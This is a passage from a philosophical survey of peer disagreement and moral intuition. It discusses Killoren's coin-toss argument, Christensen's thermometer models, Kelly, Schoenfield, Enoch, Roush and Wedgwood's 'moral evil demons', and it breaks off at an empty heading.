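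To give the natural response that Gustoff's conscience is faulty, Ferguson needs a justified reason to think so, and he cannot get one merely from the fact that his own intuitions seem true to him. The standard account also has difficulty appealing to a faulty conscience. Besong asks why a bad origin should prevent an intuition from justifying a belief if the origin of an intuition has nothing to do with whether it justifies one.

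Audi responds that it is very hard to be justified in thinking that an opponent has considered the matter carefully and is as rational about it as oneself, since hidden assumptions or religious commitments may be influencing him. Besong thinks this would make disagreement too easy to dismiss. He describes a retired logician, Simon Freach, who tells a class that if A and B are not both true, then neither is true. A first-year graduate student says that this is a mistake. Simon knows very little about the student's state of mind, but that does not entitle him to ignore her. Few people can show that they are free from hidden influences, so it seems unfair to require this only of those who disagree with them.

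Shafer-Landau would respond that Ferguson can look for an argument for the belief. Besong answers that the premises would have to rest on further intuitions, which at best feel as compelling as the first intuition, so an argument could not give the belief more support than it already had. This conclusion is too strong, because independent sources can jointly support a belief better than any one of them does alone, as when Ann and Ben separately arrive at the same answer. Besong objects that if support added up like this, people could make a belief as secure as they liked by combining all their intuitions in one long argument, but that shows only that irrelevant intuitions should not count.

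His better answer is that Gustoff can look for an argument too. When the professors meet again two weeks later, Gustoff finds it self-evident that we should benefit those who please us and harm those who displease us, and Ferguson finds it self-evident that we should be good to everyone. They now disagree about a general principle as well as about the poor.

### Moral character as a tiebreaker

Besong prefers a view on which how much an intuition justifies a belief depends partly on how the intuition feels and partly on something else, such as the moral character of the person who has it. If Ferguson is a decent man and Gustoff is a cruel one, Ferguson's intuition gives his belief more support than Gustoff's gives his, even though the two intuitions feel the same.

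This agrees with the common opinion that kind and fair-minded people are better judges of right and wrong. But one of the thermometers in the pail may be accurate too. Suppose it is Mark's. Nobody thinks that Mark may therefore go on believing that the water is at 50 degrees, because he has no idea that his thermometer is the accurate one. It is unclear why Ferguson's good character should justify keeping a disputed moral belief when Mark's accurate thermometer doesn't justify keeping his belief about the water.

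A defender of Besong's view could say that good character, unlike a thermometer, may help a person recognise bad character in others. Ferguson might correctly perceive that contempt for the weak is a sign of cruelty, which would give him a justified belief that breaks the tie. But Gustoff might be just as sure that Ferguson's kindness is a sign of softness. Besong's view can explain how Ferguson could know that he is right, provided that he really is the better man. However, Gustoff could imitate any way it gives Ferguson of establishing this, and anyone who accepts Sidgwick's demand for independent proof will think Ferguson needs a way that Gustoff could not imitate.

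### Intuition and the toss of a coin

Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, asks whether there is any good reason to think intuition is no better than tossing a coin. In the paper's example, Jeb and Matt each want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and does what seems right to him. Matt tosses a coin, taking heads to mean the act is right and tails to mean it is wrong. If Jeb's method is no better than Matt's, people who rely on their intuitions do not even know how to aim at acting rightly.

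Intuition does not have to be very reliable to pass this test. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time has a reason to bet on heads, though hardly a reason to believe that the next toss will be heads. Killoren therefore counts intuition as better than a coin if some intuitions justify a credence above 0.5 in what they support. He assumes that an intuition does not make itself true and that people have no other source of information about morality. If the second assumption is true and intuition fails the test, moral reasoning of every kind fails as well.

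The argument he considers has four premises:

1. If intuition is better than a coin toss, then some of a person's own intuitions justify her in moving away from a credence of 0.5.
2. Other people's intuitions count for as much as her own, unless there is some reason to give them less weight.
3. There is no such reason if she correctly considers the other people to be her peers or superiors. (This is Killoren's version of the Equal Weight View.)
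4. Most of her peers and superiors have the intuition that slavery is permissible in a typical case from the American South before the Civil War.

It seems to follow that if intuition is better than a coin toss, she should be more confident than not that slavery was permissible there. Killoren admits in a note that the premises do not strictly entail this, because she must also, for example, be able to know that the fourth premise is true and have no other evidence about slavery. But he thinks these gaps are easy to fill, and that anyone who is sure slavery was wrong would have to abandon intuition rather than accept the conclusion.

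A large number of judges can make the conclusion much stronger. Suppose that 1,000 judges are each right only 51 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and that they find slavery permissible by 600 to 400. If the odds were even beforehand, they are now about 3,000 to 1 that slavery is permissible. Real people learn their attitudes to slavery from one another, so their errors are far from independent and the true figure would be much lower.

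There is also a problem with giving up intuition to avoid the conclusion. If people have no other source of information about morality, someone who abandons intuition no longer has any reason to think that slavery was wrong, and her credence should fall to 0.5. She would lose the very conviction that led her to reject intuition. She can keep it only by rejecting one of the premises, and Killoren takes the third and fourth to be the only serious candidates.

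### Slaveholders as peers

To reject the fourth premise, one could argue that people who found slavery acceptable were worse judges than those who did not. Killoren finds this surprisingly hard to show without assuming that slavery is wrong. A slaveholder who thought it wrong to enslave his own mother but permissible to enslave another woman might have been unable to explain the difference. But many people think it wrong to push the man off the footbridge and permissible to divert a trolley towards one person, and Killoren does not think they are inconsistent just because they cannot explain the difference either.

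Ignorance is another possible explanation, but slaveholders lived among slaves, knew that they could marry and speak English, and had seen the cruelties of slavery themselves. Many did believe that people of African descent were like children, but Killoren remarks that it would be wrong to enslave people even if this were true. Finally, the slaveholders' intuitions conflict with ours on many other subjects, which may show that somebody is unreliable but does not show who.

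Killoren is probably too generous to the slaveholders here, since they had a lot of money at stake. But self-interest would not explain why people who didn't profit from slavery accepted it.

One could also deny that most people ever shared the slaveholders' view. Killoren suggests that slavery may have seemed wrong to many people who practised it anyway because it was profitable. He adds that the population has grown so much since 1800 that, among all the people who have ever lived, opponents of slavery might outnumber its supporters. On the usual estimates, however, well over half of all human births took place before 1800. He concludes that the fourth premise is neither obviously true nor obviously false, and turns to the third.

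### Rigged watches and the two tribes

Killoren's objection to the third premise begins with a watchmaker in an experiment where tens of thousands of equally skilled watchmakers each make a watch. Alex, a psychologist, guesses the time and searches the other watchmakers' watches until he finds one that matches his guess. He then shows it to her alongside her own. Hers reads 11:56, and the other, made by Smith, reads 11:50. She considers Smith her equal, but she should trust her own watch, because Alex would probably have found a watch to match his guess whatever the time was. Killoren calls her encounter with Smith's watch "rigged". Similarly, if Alex searched ten thousand peers for ten who found slavery permissible, meeting those ten would give nobody much reason to change their mind.

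This is a good objection to the third premise as Killoren words it, but not to the Equal Weight View as Elga states it. Elga asks what chance the watchmaker would have given herself of being right if the two watches disagreed *in these circumstances*, which include the way Alex chose Smith's watch. Killoren proposes a better version of the view, which gives a peer's intuition equal weight unless the encounter with it is rigged. He accepts that this version could still require people to stop opposing slavery if a random sample of everyone who has ever lived favoured it.

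He therefore argues that evolution rigs even a random sample. Suppose that one gene makes people find slavery wrong and another makes them find it permissible. A disease kills everyone in Tribe A who has the second gene, and a different disease kills everyone in Tribe B who has the first. Lisa, a survivor in Tribe A, finds slavery wrong. She then visits Tribe B and discovers that everyone there finds it permissible. Killoren says this should not impress her, because after the disease she could not have met anyone there who thought otherwise, even if only 1 per cent of the tribe had found slavery permissible beforehand. But the disease in her own tribe, he argues, gives her no reason to distrust her own intuition, because it "permitted" her to keep that intuition and did not rig her encounter with it. He says the same of her descendant Rob, who inherits the intuition many generations later.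 If cultural or biological evolution has shaped real intuitions about slavery in a similar way, an opponent of slavery today may give little weight to the intuitions of people shaped by a different process.

Killoren accepts that Rick, a member of Tribe B, may dismiss Lisa's intuition for the same reason and keep believing that slavery is permissible, even after they have agreed on all the facts about the two diseases. This is uncomfortable, but the argument's main problem arises if Lisa knew Rick before the diseases struck and had never asked him about slavery. Afterwards she finds him alive and learns that he thinks it permissible. If he had thought it wrong, he would have died and she would never have learned of his intuition, but she would also have died if she had thought it permissible. The diseases permitted both intuitions in the same way, so on Killoren's own distinction she has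 no reason to discount his. The rest of Tribe B are poor evidence because Lisa met only the survivors, not because they are other people.

The step from disease to culture is even weaker. Lisa would not have lived long with the opposite intuition, but a modern opponent of slavery could easily have held it all her life if she had grown up in a slaveholding family in 1850. Her culture gave her the right intuition rather than letting her survive because she already had it, and a different culture would have given her another. Killoren cannot avoid this problem by relying on genes, because he argues that genetic differences are very unlikely to explain why intuitions about slavery differ so much between cultures.

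Killoren also concedes, in a note, that the defence may fail if the process that produced a person's own opposition to slavery usually produces support for it. He considers members of the Ku Klux Klan, who arguably share his culture, but thinks they are too rare to matter. Abolitionists and slaveholders before the Civil War are a harder case for him, because they had much the same language, religion and political institutions. If they count as products of one culture, an abolitionist could not have dismissed the slaveholders' intuitions in Killoren's way.

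Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, says the defence shows only that some popular arguments against intuition fail. Even if it succeeded, it would not show that intuition is more reliable than a coin toss.

### How much each argument would establish

Besong's condition applies to one belief at a time. If the standard account is true, Ferguson loses his belief about the poor when he talks to Gustoff, but he keeps his belief that lying is wrong until he meets someone who disagrees and whose intuition is as strong as his. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion applies to all the moral beliefs of informed adults at once, but it is less demanding for each one. Ferguson could keep most of his beliefs if he had some reason to think them more reliable than moral beliefs in general, and the fact that almost nobody denies them might be enough.

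Killoren's opponent wants to show that moral intuitions are worthless, but disagreement alone could hardly ever show this. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, this shows only that one of them is wrong. They would have to disagree on every such question to prove that they do no better on average than a coin toss. In a larger group, people would have to split evenly on every question, and nobody thinks they do.

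The slavery example is troubling in a different way, because whole societies seem to have agreed on the wrong answer. Comparing intuitions within such a society would not have revealed the mistake. We call it a mistake because slavery seems wrong to us, so we are trusting our own intuition over theirs.

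## Treating one's own judgement as an instrument reading

The owner of a thermometer can look up its record to decide how far to trust it. It is harder to assess one's own judgement, because one has to use that same judgement to decide how far to trust anything. Roger White treats other people as thermometers when he uses their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, and in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* he asks whether he should treat himself the same way. If he should, he apparently cannot reasonably trust his own convictions over someone else's unless he already had reason to think himself more likely to be right. People who disagree about difficult questions often have no such reason.

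White appeals to probability to suggest that the predicament may not be as bad as it seems. Probability helps in at least one way, because when two equally good judges give conflicting answers, the odds set by other evidence don't change. If that evidence already favoured yes, the judge who said yes could keep thinking so without claiming to be the better judge. But this doesn't help someone whose only evidence is what went into her own answer.

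### Carmen and the drug

Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, works out in detail what treating oneself as a thermometer would involve. A completely reliable source tells Carmen two facts about a party: Karla went if and only if Kayla did not, and either Kayla went or Layla and Lola both went. Carmen correctly concludes that if Layla did not go, Karla did not go either. (If Layla stayed away, Kayla must have gone, so Karla did not.) Carmen is very confident of her conclusion until she learns that, before she started, somebody slipped her a drug that makes people get 20 per cent of such problems wrong. She has taken it before and made mistakes at that rate, even when she felt perfectly clear-headed. Christensen thinks her credence should fall to about 0.8, even though her reasoning was faultless.

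Carmen arrives at 0.8 by asking how likely her conclusion is to be true, given that a person with her record became very confident of it while on this drug. Christensen's Simple Thermometer Model turns this into a general rule. If someone reaches a credence in a claim and then gets evidence about how well they were thinking, they should treat that credence as an indicator, set aside the reasoning that produced it, and adopt whatever credence the indicator then supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* lists this idea, that we should match our confidence to our expected reliability as if we were measuring instruments, as one of four approaches to self-doubt.

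The correction can also be upwards. In another of Christensen's examples, a forecaster who is planning a picnic has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. She should become more confident of rain. A person's judgement is still useful when its bias is known, just as a thermometer is still useful to someone who knows that it reads too high in direct sunlight.

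### What one has to set aside

The simple model also applies to disagreement, because a friend's contrary opinion is evidence about one's own reliability, much as the drug is. Suppose Alison, who has taken nothing, solves the same problem in the same way. She then learns that a friend with an equally good record in logic accepts both facts but doubts that the conclusion follows. Christensen thinks it would be irrational for her to dismiss her friend with what he calls the "quick argument":

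1. Karla went if and only if Kayla did not.
2. Either Kayla went or Layla and Lola both went.
3. So if Layla did not go, Karla did not go either.
4. My friend believes otherwise.
5. So my friend is wrong this time.

The argument is valid and nobody disputes its premises, so even overwhelming evidence that Alison's friend is the better logician would not weaken it. Alison could use it against any number of experts. But she is relying on the very reasoning that her friend's doubts call into question.

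The independence requirement rules this out. Under it, anyone judging who is mistaken must set aside the reasoning in dispute, which is close to what Sidgwick demanded of a philosophic mind. Alison may take into account that her friend is drunk, but not that her friend has got this puzzle wrong.

Without such a requirement, people could just as easily ignore evidence about their own state of mind. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that she is at an altitude where people may be short of oxygen, and that pilots there get such calculations right only half the time. A cocky pilot could accept that figure and still reply that she does have enough fuel, that she judged that she has enough, and that she must therefore have judged correctly this time.

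The requirement still allows a person to dismiss some dissenters on the basis of her own reasoning. Suppose Alison's friend had never heard the two facts, and doubted the conclusion only because claims like it had been true of just one in five of their friends' parties. Christensen thinks the quick argument would then be excellent, because Alison would know something her friend did not, and her friend's opinion would give her no reason to doubt her logic. It is much harder to say how much someone should set aside when the disputed reasoning is bound up with her other beliefs, and Christensen admits that existing versions of the requirement are vague on this point.

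### Kelly's objection

Kelly objects that people who give equal weight to each other's opinions ignore the evidence that the opinions came from. Suppose two people share a large body of evidence that makes a claim unlikely. One has a credence of 0.2 in the claim, which is the reasonable response, and the other has a credence of 0.8. If both move to 0.5, the person who judged well has to move as far as the person who judged badly. Kelly grants that the better judge should move somewhat, but he finds it implausible that the original evidence should stop mattering once two people have formed opinions about it.

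The consequences are worse when both people make the same mistake. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 but they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, averaging makes 0.8 the reasonable credence for them, even if they then give each other the same weak reasons. Kelly adds that if averaging settles what two or three people should believe, it is hard to see why it wouldn't settle what one person should believe. Any credence a competent person happened to have would then be reasonable.

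A defender of equal weight could answer that a reasonable belief requires both splitting the difference and having judged the evidence well to begin with. But in the case of 0.2 and 0.8, both people would end up with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, and Kelly thinks that credence cannot be reasonable for one of them and unreasonable for the other.

He also uses the comparison with instruments to argue against the Equal Weight View. Suppose he builds a weather machine, and it rains on 70 per cent of the days after the machine enters a certain state. His own forecasts of rain, and those of his peers, are about as reliable. Nobody would let the machine's state override all the other evidence about the weather, so it is odd to let the forecasters' opinions override it. He argues that if opinions are instrument readings, people should weigh them together with everything else they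 know.

On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what two people should believe after sharing their conclusions depends on both the original evidence and the fact that each responded to it as they did. His main example is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, one after another. The proof is sound, but each colleague independently says it is not. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain once the whole profession has rejected the proof, and infers that she should lose at least a little confidence after the first colleague rejects it. But a genuine proof is very strong evidence, and it still counts after one colleague's mistake.

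The relative weight of the original evidence and peers' opinions varies from case to case. As more peers reach their opinions independently, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less, until the Total Evidence View and the Equal Weight View have nearly the same implications. But if a friend says that each diner's share is $450 when the whole bill is less than that, the bill shows that the friend is wrong, and the friend's good record hardly counts.

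Kelly also doubts the Equal Weight View because of what would follow if a body of evidence permitted a small range of credences. Two people with different credences in that range might each regard the other as perfectly reasonable, and it is hard to see why either would have to change their credence. Kelly thinks defenders of the view must deny that this can happen, and so must hold that every body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each claim. That is a strong commitment for a view that the thermometer analogy can make seem almost trivially true.

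Kelly replies that the thermometers' owners see only two numbers, whereas people who have exchanged reasons have looked "underneath the hood". Someone who hears a friend give bad arguments has, in a sense, watched the malfunction happen. Kelly recognises that a person could open up two thermometers and still be unable to tell which one works. But he maintains that people who reason well usually have some sense that they have done so, though they cannot be certain of it. This is convincing for the mathematician, who really does grasp the proof. It is less convincing as advice, since her colleagues may feel just as sure that they have spotted an error. Kelly denies that two judgements are equally justified because they feel alike, but he cannot offer either side a way to find out which judgement is better justified.

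### Being a good thermometer

Christensen accepts much of this. His character Dan takes the same drug as Carmen but botches the problem and becomes extremely confident that the conclusion is false. When he hears about the drug, he reduces his credence that it is false to 0.8. He has followed the simple model exactly, but his credence does not seem reasonable, since the two facts he started from prove the conclusion true. Another character, Dex, makes a different mistake. He solves the problem correctly but is too arrogant to believe that drugs affect him, and he blames his long record of mistakes on bad luck. He therefore still rates his own reliability highly and keeps almost all of his confidence.

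Christensen concludes that the simple model is incomplete, since people need to treat themselves as thermometers and also be good ones. He compares Dan with Jocko, who irrationally believes that all black cats bring bad luck and then meets a black cat called Fluffy. To be consistent, Jocko must think that Fluffy brings bad luck. That belief is also irrational, but this doesn't show that anything is wrong with consistency.

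Another gap in the simple model is that it does not apply to Elena, who learns about the drug *before* she sees the problem. She never becomes very confident of the conclusion, so she has no initial credence to treat as a reading. Yet she has the same information as Carmen and presumably ought to end up with the same credence.

Christensen therefore prefers his Idealized Thermometer Model, which starts from the credence that the original evidence really supports. In Elena's case this is very high, because the two facts prove the conclusion. One then sets the facts aside and asks how likely the conclusion is, given that someone with Elena's record, on this drug, had reached that very high credence. The answer is about 0.8, as it was for Carmen. The estimate of reliability must also be reasonable, which solves the problem raised by Dex's case. Dan can no longer defend his credence either, although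 his blunder remains some evidence against the conclusion, just as another person's contrary opinion would be. He may therefore have to settle on a credence below 0.8.

An obvious objection is that Dan cannot follow this advice, because he is wrong about what the evidence supports. Christensen borrows Kelly's answer that people ought to believe what their evidence supports, even though they are always fallible about what that is. This fairly defends the model as a standard for assessing beliefs. But when two people each suspect the other of Dan's mistake, it does not help them tell which of them has made it.

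Christensen illustrates another consequence of the idealized model with a stronger drug, which almost always leads people to the opposite of the right answer. Elena knows she has taken it. The facts seem to her to prove the conclusion, so she infers that they probably disprove it, and her credence in it becomes very low. According to the model, this credence is rational. But Elena now thinks that the facts disprove the conclusion, and if they did, the model would assign her a very high credence. So if she accepts the model, she has to regard her low credence as irrational, though probably accurate. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will. Christensen accepts the result, on the grounds that a person who knows her reasoning is systematically misleading should prefer an accurate credence to a rational one.

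### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield calls the view that one's credence should equal one's expected reliability, estimated independently of the reasoning in question, "calibrationism". She argues that neither of its two versions is satisfactory. Suppose the pilot learns that people at her altitude judge correctly 60 per cent of the time. On one version, she should have a credence of 0.6 in whatever she judged, so she should be 60 per cent confident that she has enough fuel. On the other, she should have that credence in whatever her evidence best supports, so if she has misread the evidence, she should be 60 per cent confident that she does *not* have enough.

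Schoenfield argues that rationality would be too easy to achieve if it only required matching one's confidence in one's judgements to one's reliability. In her example, she has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins in the morning, after her coffee. One morning she sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Her expected reliability is high, so by this standard her confidence in tails is rational. If calibrationists reply that the match is only one requirement among several, then she has no rational option, because she breaks the rule if her confidence in tails is lower than her expected reliability, and her evidence does not support her belief if it matches.

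Schoenfield considers such dilemmas a serious problem. Christensen is less worried by them because he thinks even Carmen cannot meet every requirement of rationality. She remains sure of the two facts but is only 80 per cent confident of something they logically entail.

The other version of calibrationism avoids making rationality too easy to achieve, but Schoenfield finds it unmotivated. If a pilot has judged that she has enough fuel and is probably right, it is strange to tell her that she should lean towards thinking she does not. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, adds that people would seem to need to know which conclusion their evidence supports in order to follow this version. If they knew that, they could simply believe that conclusion and ignore their reliability.

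Bradley's solution is that the rival principles answer different questions, because "ought" changes its meaning with the context. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man has good reason to think that his glass contains gin, but it actually contains petrol. In one sense he ought to drink it, and in another he ought not to. Similarly, Bradley thinks that if the question is how people should proceed from the beliefs they now have, they ought to match their confidence in their judgements to how reliable those judgements are. If they have time to reconsider everything, they ought to start from what their evidence supports. If the question is only what the original evidence supports, the person who got the answer right ought to ignore the disagreement.

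This helps to explain why each principle has able defenders, but the three are not equally useful to someone in the middle of a disagreement. Alison wants to know what to believe now that her friend has contradicted her, so it doesn't help her to learn what she should believe if she ignores her friend's opinion.

### Enoch on "truthometers"

In *Not just a truthometer*, Enoch (2010) argues that people cannot and should not treat themselves as "truthometers", devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth. He also argues that this way of thinking is the main motivation for the Equal Weight View.

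In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee explains Enoch's argument with an example about chocolate. Lee and his friend Solomon regard each other as equally good judges of chocolate. They taste a mousse, and Lee thinks it was made with a variety called Guanaja, but Solomon disagrees. Lee has to rely on how things seem to him to decide what to believe about anything, including how reliable Solomon is. Much of his evidence about Solomon's reliability is how often Solomon has seemed to him to be right in the past. Each time Solomon says something that seems false to Lee, Lee gains some evidence that Solomon is the less reliable of the two. The disagreement about the mousse gives him more of this evidence, so he should now trust Solomon less than himself, unless he has some special reason not to, such as being drunk himself.

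Solomon can reason in the same way about Lee. Enoch answers that Lee marks Solomon down for denying that the mousse is Guanaja when it *is* Guanaja, not for disagreeing with him, which would count equally against them both. Lee can only get at the facts about the mousse through his own judgement, but he is judging those facts, not his own state of mind.

This looks very much like the quick argument. According to Lee, Enoch accepts that the procedure begs the question but considers this harmless, and even necessary to avoid radical scepticism. Enoch is right that nobody can check all of their faculties without relying on some of them, but Alison only has to set aside one piece of reasoning. She can still use her memory of how she and her friend did on earlier puzzles. In a similar example of Justin's, two copy-editors work for a magazine with a strict style guide, which usually allows only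 one correct way to edit a text. They can compare their records without assuming that either has edited today's article correctly.

Enoch is also right that a peer's error is evidence about the peer, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that the peer is the one who erred. Suppose that Lee and Solomon are each equally likely to be good judges, who are right 90 per cent of the time about whether a chocolate is Guanaja, or poor ones, who are right half the time, and that their errors are independent. If the label on the packet showed that Solomon was wrong, the chance that he is a poor judge would rise from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent. If Lee learns only that they disagree, it rises to about 60 per cent, and so does the chance that Lee himself is a poor judge. Lee could mark Solomon down further than himself only if he were already more confident in his own answer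 than in Solomon's, but whether he may be more confident is the question he was trying to settle.

Lee reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He considers whether Enoch could say that trusting oneself more is rational for someone who has tasted the mousse, though not for an onlooker who has only heard the two verdicts. But even the person who has tasted it can see that he is fallible and that his friend thinks he is wrong, so his own point of view includes these facts. Machuca (2024) argues that in real disputes people have limited or inaccurate information about their own and their opponents' competence, so they can rarely break the tie in their own favour by trusting themselves.

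Enoch thinks the right response to disagreement depends on how well justified people's background beliefs are, not that they should always hold firm. He also thinks there is very little general theory to give. Justin counts Enoch's paper among those arguing that the conciliatory view relies on false principles. If the independence requirement is one of those principles, the objection looks weak, because without it Alison could dismiss anyone.

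### Two thermometers without equal weight

One can accept the comparison with instruments and still reject the Equal Weight View. In *Second Guessing*, Roush considers an eyewitness who is 95 per cent sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Her rule is that if someone has a credence of *n* in a claim, and thinks the claim has a probability of *z* of being true when they have that credence, they should change their credence to *z*. She applies the same rule to other people's credences, so one's own belief has no special standing as evidence.

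Roush argues that this kind of self-correction need not go on forever, even though one could doubt the corrected credence too, because each further correction needs new evidence. To correct herself again after moving from 0.95 to 0.7, for example, the witness would need to know how often she had been right when she started at 0.95 and corrected herself to 0.7. Hardly anyone has such a record, so most people should stop after a step or two.

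The rule breaks down when two peers disagree. Suppose that Roush is 90 per cent confident that her share of a restaurant bill is $45, and her friend is 90 per cent confident that it is $43. Roush thinks that when either of them is this confident, the answer has the same probability, *z*, of being right, and that *z* is above 0.5. But at most one of the two answers can be right, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, as they would if *z* were above 0.5. Her beliefs are therefore inconsistent, and the rule yields no credence.

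Roush concludes that she needs more information. If she learned that her friend had made a mistake this time, she should lean towards her own answer, and if the mistake was hers, she should lean the other way. If she had reason to think that each answer now had a probability of 0.5, she should be half-sure of each. Treating both people as thermometers does not by itself favour any of these responses. She does not use the original evidence to break the tie, as Kelly might, because her first credence already took account of that evidence and using it again would count it twice.

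The contradiction arises because Roush uses each person's reliability in general, whereas Elga's version of the Equal Weight View uses their reliability *when they disagree*. When two equally reliable people disagree about a yes-or-no question, each has a one-half chance of being right, so the information Roush finds missing is sometimes easy to supply. Her result matters most where nobody knows how likely each person is to be right when they disagree.

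### From logic puzzles to moral intuitions

Some of this carries over to moral judgement. Someone who discovers that her verdicts are harsher when she is tired has reason to correct for it, as Carmen does for the drug, and the quick argument is no better in ethics than in logic. But Carmen knows how often the drug misleads her because she can find out the right answers to logic puzzles, and it is hard to see where anyone would get a similar figure for moral judgements. Setting aside the disputed reasoning may also be harder in ethics. Schoenfield reports Elga's suggestion that when people set aside a very large part of what they believe, such as all their moral beliefs, the question of how reliable they are may have no answer. A disagreement about the footbridge case alone would not require setting aside so much. In a brute conflict of intuition, there may also be little reasoning to examine.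 Kelly describes two spectators with equally good eyesight and equally good views of a close horse race, who see different horses win. He agrees that both should suspend judgement, because each has only the way the race looked to go on, and the two appearances are equally strong evidence. If moral intuitions are appearances too, two people who have compared their intuitions about the footbridge may be in the same position as the spectators, even on Kelly's view.

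## Trust in one's own intuitions and in other people's

Nobody proves that their moral intuitions are reliable before using them. Someone who finds it obvious that the bystander may not push the man off the footbridge believes it, much as she believes what she sees and remembers. If she first needed evidence of her own reliability, it is hard to see how she could ever form a moral belief. Most philosophers who are not moral sceptics therefore allow her to trust her intuitions, in the sense of merely relying on them, until she has a reason not to.

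Unlike thermometers, moral intuitions have no track record of accuracy. Someone who trusts her own intuitions anyway can't dismiss a friend's merely because nobody has tested them, but it doesn't follow that she must trust them as much as her own.

### Trusting people because they are like oneself

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), and Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), argue that people who trust themselves are committed to trusting others. Mogensen, in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, sets out their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

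1. Unless we give in to scepticism, we must allow people to rely on their own faculties without prior evidence that these are reliable.
2. A person's basic concepts and assumptions come largely from others, whose word she has accepted since infancy. Other people's faculties also developed in similar surroundings and work in much the same way as hers.
3. It would be inconsistent to trust her own faculties and distrust others so closely related to them.
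4. So she should trust other people too, unless she has a reason not to.

The second step is a factual claim about how alike people are, and Foley recognises that disagreement is evidence against it. If a colleague finds it obvious that the bystander should push, his moral faculties may work differently from hers, which weakens her original reason for trusting him. The argument therefore gives her least reason to trust people when they disagree with her.

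However, disagreement doesn't always show that two people are unlike each other. When Christensen's watch and his friend's show different times, he trusts both watches less, rather than concluding that hers must be a different make. Similarly, two sisters with the same upbringing who disagree about the footbridge case might conclude that people like them are poor judges of such cases. In *Self-trust*, Foley compares intellectual conflicts with others to evidence about the mistakes that people in general make, which also counts against oneself. But if the two people are strangers from different cultures, a difference between them more easily explains their disagreement, and Foley's argument then allows each to keep their own view.

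Wedgwood (2010), in *The Moral Evil Demons*, finds two further arguments in Gibbard. The first is that the only basic reason to rely on one's own beliefs is that they are beliefs, and other people's beliefs are beliefs too. The second is that someone who stopped trusting others would have to rebuild, without their help, nearly everything she learned as a child. Wedgwood replies that a person needs basic trust only in some of her beliefs, and in such things as her experiences, memories and intuitions. He adds that an adult can keep relying on beliefs she absorbed uncritically in childhood without still absorbing new ones that way. But he recognizes that these replies do not answer a narrower argument, that anyone who trusts her own moral intuitions must trust moral intuitions in general.

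### Moral evil demons

Wedgwood's title alludes to Descartes, who imagined a demon deceiving him with false sensory experiences. A moral evil demon, in Wedgwood's sense, is anything that gives someone misleading moral intuitions which fit together so well that further reflection cannot expose the error. It might be an upbringing, a culture or a person's character. Unlike Descartes's demon, moral demons may well exist. If a vegetarian and a meat-eater are both rational and well informed, and each has coherent intuitions, a moral demon has probably misled at least one of them.

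A prisoner who learns that the guards routinely remove inmates' brains and keep them in vats should doubt his senses. Wedgwood thinks this does not show that everyone should doubt their moral beliefs, because the two cases differ. The prisoner could easily have had the same experiences in a vat, and his beliefs about his surroundings would then have been false. But if it is permissible to eat humanely killed chickens, it would still have been permissible had things gone somewhat differently, so someone who correctly believes it could not easily have been wrong. And if her upbringing was good, only a very different life would have given her misleading intuitions. Wedgwood suggests that the demons seem threatening because people assume something like Sidgwick's principle, which demands independent proof that the other person is the worse judge.

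Wedgwood thinks disagreement needs no special rule, just as litmus paper needs none. When the paper turns red, a chemist infers that the liquid is probably an acid, because she already thought that a liquid that turns the paper red is probably an acid. Wedgwood thinks people should respond to others' opinions in the same way, by asking how likely a claim is, given everything else they believe and the fact that this particular person denies it. Sometimes they should then defer to the other person, sometimes partly revise their own view, and sometimes conclude that the other person is mistaken. They can work this out without setting aside their own view of the disputed question.

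Suppose Ann is 95 per cent confident that pushing the man is wrong, and thinks that Ben answers such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. When he says that pushing is permissible, her confidence should fall to about 68 per cent. She now thinks Ben is probably wrong, although she had thought he would very likely be right. This is possible only because her initial confidence was above 90 per cent. If her intuition is as reliable as Ben's and she has no other evidence, treating it as an instrument reading would make her 90 per cent confident at first, and Ben's answer would reduce that to 50 per cent. So Wedgwood needs to explain why Ann's intuition may count for more with her than an equally reliable intuition of Ben's.

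### How an intuition guides belief

Wedgwood's explanation is that only Ann's own intuition can guide her directly. When she has the intuition that pushing is wrong, she can come to believe that it is wrong without thinking about her own mind. She cannot base a belief on Ben's intuition in this way. At best, she can base it on her belief that he has the intuition. Wedgwood holds that what it is rational for a person to believe depends on that person's own mental states, so he concludes that Ben's intuition cannot play the same role in Ann's thinking as her own. Michael Bergmann similarly observes that telling someone about an insight does not give them that insight.

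Wedgwood allows Ann to reason that pushing is probably wrong, that Ben denies this, and that Ben is therefore probably mistaken. Her argument is a cautious version of the quick argument that Christensen would not allow Alison to use, and Wedgwood can accept it because he rejects the independence requirement. He agrees that it would be absurd for Ann to think "I'm me, and he's not; so I'm probably right". Ben may be just as rational in thinking that Ann is mistaken, although one of them has a false belief. Wedgwood grants that disagreement may often require people to become less confident. He claims only that they may sometimes remain more confident in their own view than in the opposing one.

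Information does not count for less just because it comes indirectly. If Ann reads her own thermometer and Ben reads his to her over the telephone, she can give both readings the same weight. Wedgwood could answer that Ann has evidence that both thermometers are reliable, but no such evidence about her own moral intuition or Ben's. On his view, she needs that evidence before she relies on Ben's intuition, but not before she relies on her own.

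### Parity of Trust

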